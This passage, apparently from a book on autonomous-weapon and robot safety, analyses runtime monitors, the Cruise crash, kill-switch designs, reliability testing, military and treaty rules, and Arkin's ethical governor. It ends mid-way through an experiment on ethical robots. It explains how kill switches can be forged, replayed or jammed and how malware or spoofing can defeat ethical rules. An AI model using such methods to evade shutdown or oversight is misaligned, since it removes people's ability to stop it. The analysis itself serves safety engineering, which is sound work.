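When people are too slow, a runtime monitor can do part of their job by taking over from the main software when the machine crosses a set limit. On the unmanned truck described earlier, it could compare the distance to the nearest object ahead with the stopping distance:

speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking deceleration)

At 10 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the truck needs 12 metres to stop. If the lidar detects anything solid within, say, 15 metres and the planning software is not braking, the monitor applies the brakes. The monitor does not have to identify the object, so it would have stopped the truck for the woman whom the truck's software left off its list because of the muddy lens. A program this short is also far easier to check than the planning software.

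The monitor still misses whatever its lidar misses, and it may brake for tall grass. It also covers only the limits its designers thought of. Once it takes over, it has to put the machine into a state that is actually safe.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, designed its cars to monitor their own hardware and software and sort malfunctions into five "degraded states". A car with a harmless defect finished its shift. A car with a more serious defect pulled over, and one that had completely lost its main driving functions stopped quickly in its lane.

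On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty self-driving Cruise car. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the crash and published the investigation (Cruise, 2024). The table combines Exponent's timeline with details from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an analysis by a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University.

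| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 30 km/h, and its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
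| 5.8 | Unequal wheel rotation triggers a degraded state, and the car begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The software chose its response based on where the car had been hit. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, it would have made an emergency stop. But the woman was so close that the car's lidars could detect only her raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane, and the software placed her at the car's side. After a side collision, it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map labelled the lane's edge wrongly, so it drove on to look for an acceptable place to stop, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

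Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that had contributed. The monitors checked for malfunctions, and there were none to detect until the wheel slipped. The degraded state then stopped the car because its wheels were turning unevenly, although the software still had not identified the woman underneath. Without the degraded state, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never identified them.

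Engineers call the state the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the remaining risk isn't minimal. He argues that after a collision a car should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. A short wait would probably have been enough in this case, because the staff were connected within five seconds and one later recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the hood.

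Cruise made its cars pull over because stalled robotaxis had blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews, drawing heavy criticism. A car that stops in a traffic lane also risks being hit from behind. Cruise's mistake was to let the car choose between stopping and moving based on a guess about where a person lay. The company later recalled 950 vehicles.

Koopman and Exponent differ on whether the car could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent says in its summary that the car might not have been able to, while Koopman reads the same report's calculations as showing that immediate braking would have prevented contact. The woman landed about 6.6 metres ahead of the car, which was travelling at 8.2 metres a second. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it would have needed 4.2 metres to stop, leaving about 0.3 seconds to react. It began to brake about half a second after she landed.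 Both accounts rest on data from Cruise, and the published report has many redactions. Koopman advises readers to assume that the report shows Cruise in the most favourable light.

### When stopping is not safe

A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its safe state must be another kind of flight, such as circling, returning home or gliding to an empty field. All of these require working controls, and most require a reliable position estimate. A small helicopter drone can land almost anywhere, but some of those places, such as a motorway, are dangerous. Designers therefore often need several safe states and a rule for choosing among them, and that choice can go wrong, as it did with Cruise's car.

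Holding fire is the obvious safe state for an armed robot, but it protects civilians and friendly troops only from the robot, not from the enemy. A Patriot battery that holds fire while a real missile approaches leaves the people it is guarding exposed. Designers must also decide whether a robot that shuts down should stop where it is or drive home. The enemy can capture it if it stops, and driving home depends on sensors that may be the reason for the shutdown.

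Loitering munitions, which circle in search of a target, are a harder problem because many cannot land and be used again. Once launched, such a weapon has to come down somewhere with its explosive on board. A designer can have it fly to an empty area and destroy itself there, but if it has lost its position, it may fly to an area that isn't empty. Scharre adds that an armed machine that no longer responds to orders is a problem even if it never fires, and compares it to a mad guard dog and to a minefield that nobody intended to lay.

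### The kill switch

A remote kill switch leaves the decision to a person, which seems to avoid these difficulties, but its two basic designs have different weaknesses. Lin and colleagues' warning that an enemy could learn to trigger the switch applies to only one of them.

In the first design, the machine stops when it receives a stop command. An enemy can forge the command, or record a genuine one and play it back later. Digital signatures and a running count of messages prevent both, unless the enemy has stolen the key. These measures don't help against a jammer, which keeps the command from arriving, so the switch fails when the operator is most likely to need it.

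In the second design, the operator's station sends a steady "continue" signal, and the machine stops when the signal is missing. Jamming can no longer keep the machine running, but jamming or ordinary radio trouble can now shut it down. Suppose the station sends one signal a second, one in ten is lost at random, and the machine stops after missing five in a row. The chance of a false shutdown in an eight-hour day is then about 23 per cent. If the machine waits for ten missing signals in a row, false shutdowns practically disappear, but a truck moving at 10 metres a second would travel 100 metres before it began to stop. Real losses are harder to handle because a hill can block every signal for a minute.

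The choice depends on which outcome is worse. For a delivery robot among pedestrians, a needless stop usually does little harm, so the steady signal makes sense. For a weapon guarding a base, it would let an enemy shut the weapon down by jamming the signal. In either design, engineers need to keep the switch separate from the main computer, for example as a circuit that cuts power to the motors and the gun. Otherwise malware could make the computer ignore the switch. Each machine's switch also needs its own key, for the same reason its radio link does.

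### Planning for a failure before it happens

Monitors and kill switches act only after a person or a program has detected a problem. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that does not depend on detection. It assumes that a robot will sometimes fail without warning, and has the robot choose its movements so that a failure at any moment would do little harm. For example, a robot carrying hot water past someone in a hallway would hold the bottle on the side away from that person.

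The planner gives each possible path a cost:

motion cost + w × sum of (P × S)

P is the probability that, if the robot fails at a given point, a particular part of it or its load will harm a particular object or person. S is the severity of that harm, and w sets how much safety counts relative to efficiency. The planner sums P × S over every point on the path and everything nearby. The method assumes that the robot fails, so it omits the probability of failure.

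To estimate P, the researchers measure how much the load, seen from above, overlaps each object beneath it. They divide the overlap by the load's area and, separately, by the object's area, and use the larger result. If half of a cup's base is above a laptop, P is 0.5. If the laptop has a severity of 10, that point on the path gets a penalty of 5. Above a cushion with a severity of 2, the penalty would be 1.

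The researchers tested the scores in a simulator, where a robot arm carried an object across a table along four paths. They ran each path 60 times, with a 25 per cent chance per run that the arm would drop the object at a random moment. They set w to 1.

| Path | Motion cost | Predicted harm | Total cost | Harm measured in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
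| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The scores correctly identified the safest and most harmful paths, but they rated path 1 slightly safer than path 3, and in the simulation it did eight times as much harm. They also greatly understated the differences between paths. Nguyen and colleagues describe path 2, which had the lowest total cost, as the best balance. Yet it did 14 times as much measured harm as path 3, whose total cost was less than 1 per cent higher. With w at 1.2 instead of 1, path 3 would have had the lowest total cost. Each path had only about 15 drops, so a few unlucky ones could account for part of the gap.

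The evidence is preliminary. The researchers simulated only dropped objects, set the severities by hand and have not built the scores into a planner. Their estimate of P ignores the load's speed, although a moving load may fly sideways when the arm lets go. Still, the idea suits field robots, because it can also limit the harm from faults that nobody notices. A delivery drone could fly over a river instead of a market, and an armed robot could keep its gun pointed at the ground while it drives, so that a loose wire or a stray command would do less damage.

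However, it does not protect against faults in perception. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the robot knows every object around it and how easily each could be harmed. A person the robot does not know about has no effect on how the planner scores paths, so the planner could choose one that carries the load directly over his head.

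## What testing can show, and what the rules require

Armies test robots before relying on them. A long run of trials without a failure is reassuring, but how much it proves depends on the number of trials and how closely they resemble the conditions the robot will later face.

### The rule of three

Suppose a drone fails on a fraction p of its flights, and no flight affects another. The chance that n flights in a row all go well is

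(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 per cent, the drone has a 74 per cent chance of completing 30 flights without a failure, so 30 clean flights are poor evidence that it is any better than that. To put an upper limit on p, testers look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

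p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 flights without a failure, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that a drone fails on fewer than 1 per cent of its flights. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about three divided by the number of flights. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 flights without a failure. The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one test series in 20 would have finished without a failure.

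| Clean trials | Highest failure rate they leave plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 43 | 6.7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row applies to the ALMA drone's strike in January 2026. The second row shows how little 43 clean flights would have proved about the YFQ-42A's new autopilot. The rule also requires testers to count every trial. According to TechRadar, BAE Systems Bofors's release on the January event doesn't mention the strike. Outsiders who know about only some of the trials can't calculate a limit from them.

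For a machine that runs continuously, the same reasoning applies to hours. Testers need a failure-free run of about three times the MTBF they want to demonstrate. A robot needs an MTBF of about 800 hours to complete 99 per cent of its 8-hour missions, so testing a single robot would take 2,400 hours, or 300 working days.

One failure raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a failure rate as high as 1.6 per cent is still plausible after 300 flights with one failure. Engineers will normally want to fix the cause. Strictly speaking, the fix creates a new version of the software, and the count of flights starts again at zero.

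### When the trials do not match the field

If testers restarted the count after every software update, they might never finish. At 20 flights a day, 30,000 flights take more than four years, and a manufacturer may update its software every month. Testers therefore usually give the new version some credit for the old version's flights, arguing that most of the code is unchanged. This is reasonable when an update only corrects a label on a screen, but risky when it changes a component that passes data to others, because the change can break those components even if nobody touched them.

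The rule also works only if the trials are a fair sample of later use. Suppose a drone never fails in clear weather but fails on half its flights in fog, and 2 per cent of its missions will be in fog. Its true failure rate is 1 per cent. If all 30,000 test flights take place in clear weather, none will fail, and the testers will report an upper limit of 0.01 per cent, a hundredth of the true rate. More flights in clear weather would make the testers more confident without correcting the error.

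The Pentagon ran into this problem with Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite pictures. According to an April 2026 policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, Maven's image recognition had been trained mainly on pictures of the Middle East and Afghanistan. When analysts tried to use it to follow refugees in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, nothing in the software had broken, but it was of little use until the programme added satellite pictures of Ukraine to the training data.

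An enemy undermines a failure rate estimated from tests more than bad weather does. If the system fails in one case in 10,000 because of a particular pattern on a vehicle's roof, an enemy who discovers the pattern will paint it on every roof, and the failure rate against that enemy will approach 100 per cent. Ordinary test flights, however many, cannot set an upper limit on that rate, because the enemy chooses the conditions after the tests are over.

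### Five ways to test

Field trials are only one way to look for failures. The alternatives answer different questions.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Field trials | How often the whole machine fails in the conditions tried | Rare failures, and conditions nobody tried |
| Simulation | How the software behaves in a very large number of scenes | Anything the simulator omits or gets wrong |
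| Deliberate fault injection | Whether the machine copes with a particular fault | How often that fault occurs, and faults nobody injected |
| Red-team attack | That a weakness exists, if the team gets in | Whether a better or more patient attacker would succeed |
| Mathematical proof | That code meets its specification for every possible input | Whether the specification is right and its assumptions hold |

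Simulation makes it practical to run enough missions. If a simulated mission takes five minutes, 100 computers can run 30,000 of them in 25 hours. But the limit of 1 in 10,000 then applies only to the simulated drone. The runs give no information about the effects of mud or gear wear unless somebody has programmed them into the simulator.

In fault injection, engineers cause rare faults on purpose instead of waiting for them to happen. They can blur part of the supply truck's camera picture, as mud on the lens would, and see whether the truck still brakes for a pedestrian. They can also feed a software component values that it should never receive, such as a negative length.

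In *Robustness Inside Out Testing*, Katz, Zizyte and colleagues tested the path-planning program of the Husky, a wheeled robot. They recorded the messages that the program normally receives, altered some of the values and replayed the messages until the program crashed. They then used software to narrow the few thousand messages down to the one that caused the crash, a map update. The program crashed whenever the product of two numbers in this message was negative or very large.

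A crash of this kind is harmless if nothing outside the robot can produce such a message. The researchers worked backward to the robot's external inputs and found that an ordinary command could produce one. Sending the robot to any destination in a strip along the lower edge of its map crashed the program. These destinations were valid, so testers who tried only absurd values would have missed the bug. Random testing would have needed about 60,000 tests for a 90 per cent chance of hitting the strip, even if the testers already knew which inputs to vary. At that rate of about one hit in 26,000 tests, 300 random tests would have had roughly a 1 per cent chance of finding the bug.

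The random tests rarely triggered the bug because they drew from a huge range of numbers, most of them far off the map, where the robot refuses to drive. The strip was 20 units deep, so it covered a tenth of the map if the map was a square 200 units across, as the published limits suggest. A robot sent to random places on the map would then have crashed on one trip in ten. Real Huskies were not at risk, since the researchers had to modify the code slightly before an outside command could trigger the crash. The example still shows that a count of tests means little without a description of what the testers varied.

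A red team searches for weaknesses as an enemy would. A successful attack proves that the system is vulnerable, but a failed one, like the attempt on the HACMS helicopter, shows only that a team with those skills could not succeed in six weeks. The rule of three, which puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate after a run of trials without failure, does not apply to attacks because an attacker's attempts are neither random nor independent.

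Proving that software is correct is practical mainly for small programs, and it requires an exact specification of what the program should do. An engineer can specify that a runtime monitor must apply the brakes when an object is closer than 15 metres. There is no comparable specification for "recognise a civilian", so nobody can prove that a neural network does it correctly.

### The first-generation problem

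Some errors will therefore appear only in use. Lin and colleagues called this the first-generation problem in 2008. Makers of ordinary software release it, learn about errors from users and fix them in the next version. With military robots, people may die before the errors are fixed. Lin and colleagues thought it difficult, if not impossible, to certify a robot as free of errors, because a battlefield is less predictable than any test range and the robot's program may have millions of lines of code.

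A bug that causes a failure on one mission in 10,000 has a 97 per cent chance of staying hidden through 300 trials. Bugs that the tests missed appear sooner in a larger fleet, because it runs more missions. If an army buys 500 robots and sends each on two missions a day, this bug will cause a failure about once every ten days.

Lin and colleagues suggested that armies could first use such robots only in areas of heavy fighting, where they can presume that civilians have fled. This would limit the harm while the makers learn. But civilians who are old, ill or trapped often don't flee. The robots' record in an empty battle zone is also weak evidence of how they would behave in an inhabited town, just as tests in clear weather are weak evidence of how they would behave in bad weather.

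Judging robots against human soldiers, as Lin and colleagues do, sets a lower standard but still requires data. If soldiers misidentify a target once in 1,000 encounters, a robot would need about 3,000 equally difficult encounters without a misidentification to show that it does better.

### The American rules

In the United States, the Pentagon sets the main rules on testing autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2016 briefing for Congress, described the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 as the de facto national policy because no statute governed the development or use of such weapons. It also said that lawyers who review these weapons may need technical advice or even simulations, since they can't judge a weapon's legality without knowing how reliably it behaves.

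The 2023 version of the Directive requires thorough checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic tests during development and in operational conditions. These checks and tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must also complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get input from the operator. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour that emerges in complex surroundings. After any change to the system, they must test again, with automated tools where feasible, to make sure that its critical safety features still work.

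These rules cover software updates and require tests to include an enemy, which addresses two of the assumptions that undermine clean test results. But the Directive doesn't specify a failure rate or a number of trials, so officials decide case by case how much testing is enough. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

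In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a 2021 study for the US Navy, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen noted that nobody had yet put forward a weapon that required the review, nine years after the Pentagon created it. There was therefore no record by which to judge the process. They tried to make the general principles testable by turning them into 565 questions, which buyers could rewrite as contract terms and commanders could use as a pre-mission checklist. One group of questions concerns whether the tests represent the full complexity of the surroundings "to the greatest extent practicable". That is a sensible aim, but the people who decide what is practicable are usually also responsible for meeting the deadline and the budget.

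The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether major weapons have been adequately tested, and the Directive gives the Director the same task for autonomous weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Director's office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, saying some of its work was redundant. The Directive's requirements stayed the same, but fewer people outside the weapons programmes were left to check compliance.

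Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence authorisation act for 2025 requires annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys, but sets no reliability standard for them. The White House ordered an update to the Directive in June 2026, and that update could change the testing rules without a vote in Congress.

### Fast fielding or stricter proof

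Supporters of fast fielding want new weapons to fail early, during testing, as Colonel Helfrich argued after the YFQ-42A crash. The crash did not stop work on a competing aircraft, Anduril's YFQ-44A. The Air Force continued an exercise with it that week, according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*.

While a new weapon is held back for testing, soldiers may have to do the dangerous work themselves. A long test programme can also produce a weapon designed to resist jamming methods that are already out of date. In Ukraine, the Excalibur shell lost most of its accuracy to jamming within weeks, far less time than it would take to fly 30,000 trials.

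ARI wants Congress to require stricter proof, before the Pentagon signs a contract, that an AI system is robust, explainable and open to human oversight. A standard document would set out this evidence and list the tests, the training data and the known ways the system fails. ARI's main technical argument is that older weapons such as the Patriot follow rules that engineers can trace, while a neural network can fail without warning when conditions differ from its training data. It also argues that limits become harder to impose once a weapon is in service, because units depend on it and its suppliers have political allies.

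A certificate issued before the contract is weak because the software will have changed many times by the time soldiers receive it. The Directive handles this better by requiring new tests after each change. ARI's other main proposal is to give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon fires. This rests partly on a laboratory study of drivers, and it fits poorly with ARI's own account of the Patriot shootdowns, in which operators with less than ten seconds could not meaningfully overrule the machine.

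A contract dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, involved similar priorities. According to ARI, the Pentagon wanted immediate, full use of the model's capabilities, while Anthropic wanted to keep its safety guardrails. ARI holds that current AI can't be relied on for lethal decisions unless a person can notice its failures and interrupt them.

Both camps are right about different faults. A quick programme of 300 flights will probably expose a fault that occurs once in 100 flights, and finding such faults early makes sense even if a few uncrewed aircraft are lost. Faults that occur once in 10,000 flights will mostly go undetected until the aircraft are in service, whether the tests last six months or three years. Stricter proof is most useful for the small parts that limit the damage when a fault appears, such as the runtime monitor, the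 kill switch and the barriers between software compartments.

### The Geneva text of September 2026

International rules on reliability are at an earlier stage. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts weapons regarded as indiscriminate or excessively harmful. In early September 2026, after more than a decade of talks, its 128 member states agreed on a non-binding text about autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and the United States pressed for flexible wording, including on human judgement.

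The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the negotiators' December draft, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The following January, some participants complained that the draft left out earlier agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

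Some of it had returned by the final week. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Armenia's delegate that day welcomed the draft's "safeguards concerning reliability and bias" and hoped they would be kept. The chair had also deleted a paragraph because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

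The talks went on for another day and night. The chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots told Reuters that states had "substantially diluted" three years of work in the last hours. Her group criticised the definition of an autonomous weapon and the measures to protect civilians, so Armenia's praise for the draft is weak evidence that the final safeguards are strong.

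According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair explained before the adoption that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. This prevents a state from exempting a weapon by calling its autonomous mode secondary. It also makes test results harder to interpret, because trials can show that a weapon is able to select its own targets but can't easily show that it is unable to.

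The text gives outsiders little power to check a state's weapons. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations and that each state reviews its own weapons under its existing duties. It added that nothing in the report should oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Other states may read the text differently, but without access to the code and data, an outside expert could test a weapon only by observing how it behaves, which requires the many trials that the rule of three implies.

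In November the treaty's review conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered negotiations on a binding treaty at once. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. To apply such a ban, states would have to agree on how much testing is needed to show that a weapon is predictable enough.

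## What happens to programmed ethical rules when the machine is faulty

A rule such as "do not fire if a civilian is near" can work every time in tests on a machine without faults, but in war lenses get dirty, gears wear and an enemy may alter the software. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is the best-known design for building such rules into a weapon, and it is detailed enough to show where each of these faults would take effect.

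### How the ethical governor decides

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a governor placed between the software that decides to attack and the hardware that carries out the attack. The governor allows or blocks each proposed shot. It is named after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within safe limits.

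The governor receives the proposed action, the output of the perception software, the stored rules and any intelligence from the military network. The perception software gives each object a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a measure of certainty. Commanders set the minimum certainty for each class before the mission.

From this information the governor derives simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a hospital". It derives them afresh for every proposed shot and checks them against two kinds of rules. Prohibitions forbid an attack in certain circumstances and come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement. Obligations come from the rules of engagement and require an attack, for example "enemy convoys must be engaged". The robot may fire only if

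no active prohibition applies AND at least one active obligation applies

If nothing obliges the robot to fire, it continues its mission without firing.

A shot that passes both checks goes to a program that estimates the damage. This program starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the permitted release position that would do the least harm. If that harm is too great for the target's military importance, which commanders rate from one to five, the program tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, the governor blocks the shot.

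Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. It blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the rules protect cultural property, which included the cemetery. In another scenario, a convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a position for releasing the weapon that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, which the rules allowed as limited collateral damage. The weapon data were hypothetical, and the drone identified its target correctly both times. The researchers call accurate identification a major assumption of their work.

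People keep some control. The governor considers a shot only if someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. Each rule has a marker showing whether it is active, which operators can use to override the rule. Changing the stored laws of war requires two-key permission. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that military lawyers would receive a message for later review, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from illegal attacks. He did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use the design.

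### A sentry with five faults

Suppose an armed robot patrols the edge of a supply depot. Its rules allow it to fire at armed intruders inside an authorised zone on its map, but require it to hold fire if a civilian is within 50 metres of the target. Each of the following faults could lead it to shoot someone it should not.

A sentry's sensors can miss a civilian. On a hot afternoon, the ground is about as warm as human skin, so a woman 20 metres behind an intruder barely shows up on the thermal camera, and dust covers the ordinary camera. The governor therefore receives no report of a civilian and allows the shot.

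A worn gun mount can misdirect a permitted shot. No civilian is within 50 metres of the intruder, so the governor correctly allows the shot. But the mount has half a degree of slack. At 200 metres, the bullet passes 1.7 metres to one side of the intruder and continues toward a road a kilometre away, far outside the circle that the rule covers.

A bug leaves the sentry's list of people eight seconds out of date. The list shows a boy 60 metres from the intruder, but he has been walking toward the man at 1.5 metres a second and is now only 48 metres away. The governor recalculates its facts for each shot, but it uses the old list, so it still places the boy 60 metres away.

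Spoofing shifts the area that the sentry treats as its authorised zone. If a false satellite signal makes the sentry place itself 120 metres south of its true position, it also places everything it detects 120 metres too far south. A village watchman with a rifle, standing 100 metres north of the zone, then appears to be 20 metres inside it.

If malware changes the marker on the civilian rule from active to inactive, the governor will not check whether a civilian is near, because it retrieves only active rules.

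| Fault | What goes wrong | Is the rule intact? | What could reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor misses the civilian | The list of people is incomplete | Yes | A different kind of sensor |
| Worn gun mount | The bullet misses the approved target | Yes | A position sensor on the gun itself |
| Old data | The list describes the past | Yes | A time limit on every reading |
| Spoofed position | The zone is in the wrong place | Yes | A comparison with known landmarks |
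| Malware | The governor skips the rule | No | A comparison with a signed copy of the rules |

Only the malware changes the governor's rules. In the other four cases, the governor applies its rules correctly, but the sentry still endangers people the rules were meant to protect. An inspector who compared the stored rules with the originals in those four cases would find no difference.

The governor's logic also handles missing information in a risky way. The sentry can't fire if the perception software loses sight of the intruder, because the statement "target identified" is then missing, but it can fire if the software loses sight of the woman and the statement "civilian within 50 metres" is missing. Designers could reverse this by requiring fresh confirmation that the whole 50-metre circle is visible and empty. The sentry would then hold fire when dust covered its camera or its data were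 old. This would not help if the software saw the woman clearly but mistook her for a bush, and it would stop the sentry from firing whenever a wall or ditch hid part of the circle.

### The same rule with a worse detector

Suppose a fleet of these sentries has 10,000 encounters with armed intruders in which every other rule permits a shot, and a civilian is within 50 metres in 500 of them. If the detector misses 2 per cent of these civilians, it misses them in 10 encounters. If dirt and wear raise the miss rate to 30 per cent, it misses them in 150. Not every shot fired in these encounters would hit a civilian, but the danger is 15 times greater even though the rule is the same.

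The fleet's records would be misleading about the change. Leaving false alarms aside, they would show that the healthy sentries held fire for a civilian 490 times and the degraded ones 350 times. A commander might conclude that civilians had learned to stay away from the depot.

Most sentries would be healthy most of the time, so the average depends on how long a fault goes unnoticed. With one such silent fault per 1,000 hours and an inspection every 100 hours, a sentry spends about 5 per cent of its time degraded, as calculated earlier. The average miss rate is then

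0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%

or 17 encounters out of the 500. If the army inspects only every 1,000 hours, the sentries are degraded about 37 per cent of the time. The average miss rate rises to about 12 per cent, or roughly 60 encounters.

### Better than soldiers, but not perfect

Supporters of armed robots can reply that a robot only needs to do better than human soldiers, the standard that Lin and his co-authors adopted from Arkin. Peter Lee, a professor of applied ethics, similarly assumes that ethics in war means making better or worse choices, often in seemingly impossible situations.

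Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), in *Robots in War*, support the case for robots with programmed ethical rules by citing a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, published in 2006. About 10 per cent said they had unnecessarily mistreated a noncombatant, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. A robot could well do better here. But the survey does not measure how often soldiers overlook a civilian near a target, the error a degraded sensor causes.

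If soldiers at the depot would overlook the civilian in, say, 8 per cent of such encounters, fault-free robot sentries would do much better. Robots inspected every 100 hours would still do better, at 3.4 per cent, but those inspected every 1,000 hours would do worse. At these rates, the robots lose their advantage once they spend more than about a fifth of their time degraded. Requiring robots to do better than soldiers is reasonable, but they have to meet that standard in the condition in which the army actually keeps them.

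Arkin has since worked on ways to measure whether a weapon is good enough. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an undated paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues on work funded by DARPA, proposes simulating many versions of a mission and scoring the weapon's conduct. Zero means that the proposed use is illegal, one means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean that it exceeds that minimum. Letters record abilities beyond what the law requires, such as deliberately reducing harm to civilians. The paper describes the method but reports no scores for any weapon. The method could show how worn or deceived machines behave only if the simulated missions included them.

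### What a proof of ethical choice covers

Mathematical proof can provide stronger evidence about a machine's choices than simulation can. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and other computer scientists have used model checking, in which a program checks every state that a decision system can reach. This can prove that the system always chooses the available option ranked least bad, based on what it believes about its situation.

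Such a proof about the sentry would remain valid when the thermal camera missed the woman, when the data about the boy were old and when the watchman seemed to be inside the zone. In all three cases the governor applied its rules correctly to false information. With the worn mount, both the information and the choice were correct, but the bullet still went astray. Malware would make the proof irrelevant because the sentry would no longer use the rules that the proof covers.

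The proof is still useful because it rules out mistakes in the decision logic, such as two rules that interact in a way nobody intended. These mistakes are hard to find by testing. After a wrongful shooting, the proof could also let investigators concentrate on the sensors, the gun and possible tampering.

### Whether to hold fire when in doubt

Designers can respond to a sentry's false beliefs by making it more cautious. Arkin's governor already blocks the robot from firing at a target it can't identify with enough certainty. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, also favours caution by counting a person as a civilian when their status is in doubt.

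However, holding fire can endanger the people in the depot, whom the sentry is there to protect. Suppose its normal detector also mistakenly reports a civilian in 5 per cent of the 9,500 encounters without one. Engineers could make the detector report a civilian on weaker evidence, so that it would miss fewer real civilians but raise more false alarms.

| Setting | Civilians missed | False alarms | Encounters with an overlooked civilian | Intruders let through by mistake |
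|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2% | 5% | 10 | 475 |
| Cautious | 0.5% | 20% | 2.5 | 1,900 |

The cautious setting avoids 7.5 shots near an overlooked civilian and lets 1,425 more intruders through, or 190 for each shot avoided. It is better only if such a shot does, on average, more than 190 times as much harm as an intruder who gets through. That may be true if the intruders steal fuel, but it is unlikely if they carry bombs. These rates are invented, but real detectors also raise more false alarms when they are set to miss fewer civilians. Nobody can therefore choose the right setting without knowing what the robot is guarding and against whom.

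An enemy can also exploit the sentry's caution. If it holds fire whenever it detects a civilian, an attacker could carry a dummy in civilian clothes. Degraded sensors make the problem worse, because a sentry that holds fire whenever its view is poor leaves the depot unguarded in every dust storm.

If there is enough time, the sentry often has options other than firing or doing nothing. Arkin and his colleagues suggest that a robot unsure of its target could manoeuvre to identify it with more certainty. It could also sound a warning, close a gate or call a guard.

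### When ethical software helps an attacker

Some critics think programming ethics into a robot creates new dangers. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) tested this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two humanoid robots. One stood in for a person choosing between two buttons, one that brought a reward and one that brought a penalty. The other robot was its assistant and had information about which button brought the reward.

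About once a second, the assistant predicted where it and the "human" would end up if it did nothing, walked to either button or pointed at either one. It then gave each of them a value,

value = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

where d is the final distance in metres from the wrong button. Someone standing on the wrong button gets a value of 0.08, and someone a metre or more away gets a value close to 1. The ethical version of the robot chose the action with the highest value for the human. If the human walked toward the wrong button, the robot pointed to the right one, and if the human was already going the right way, it did nothing.

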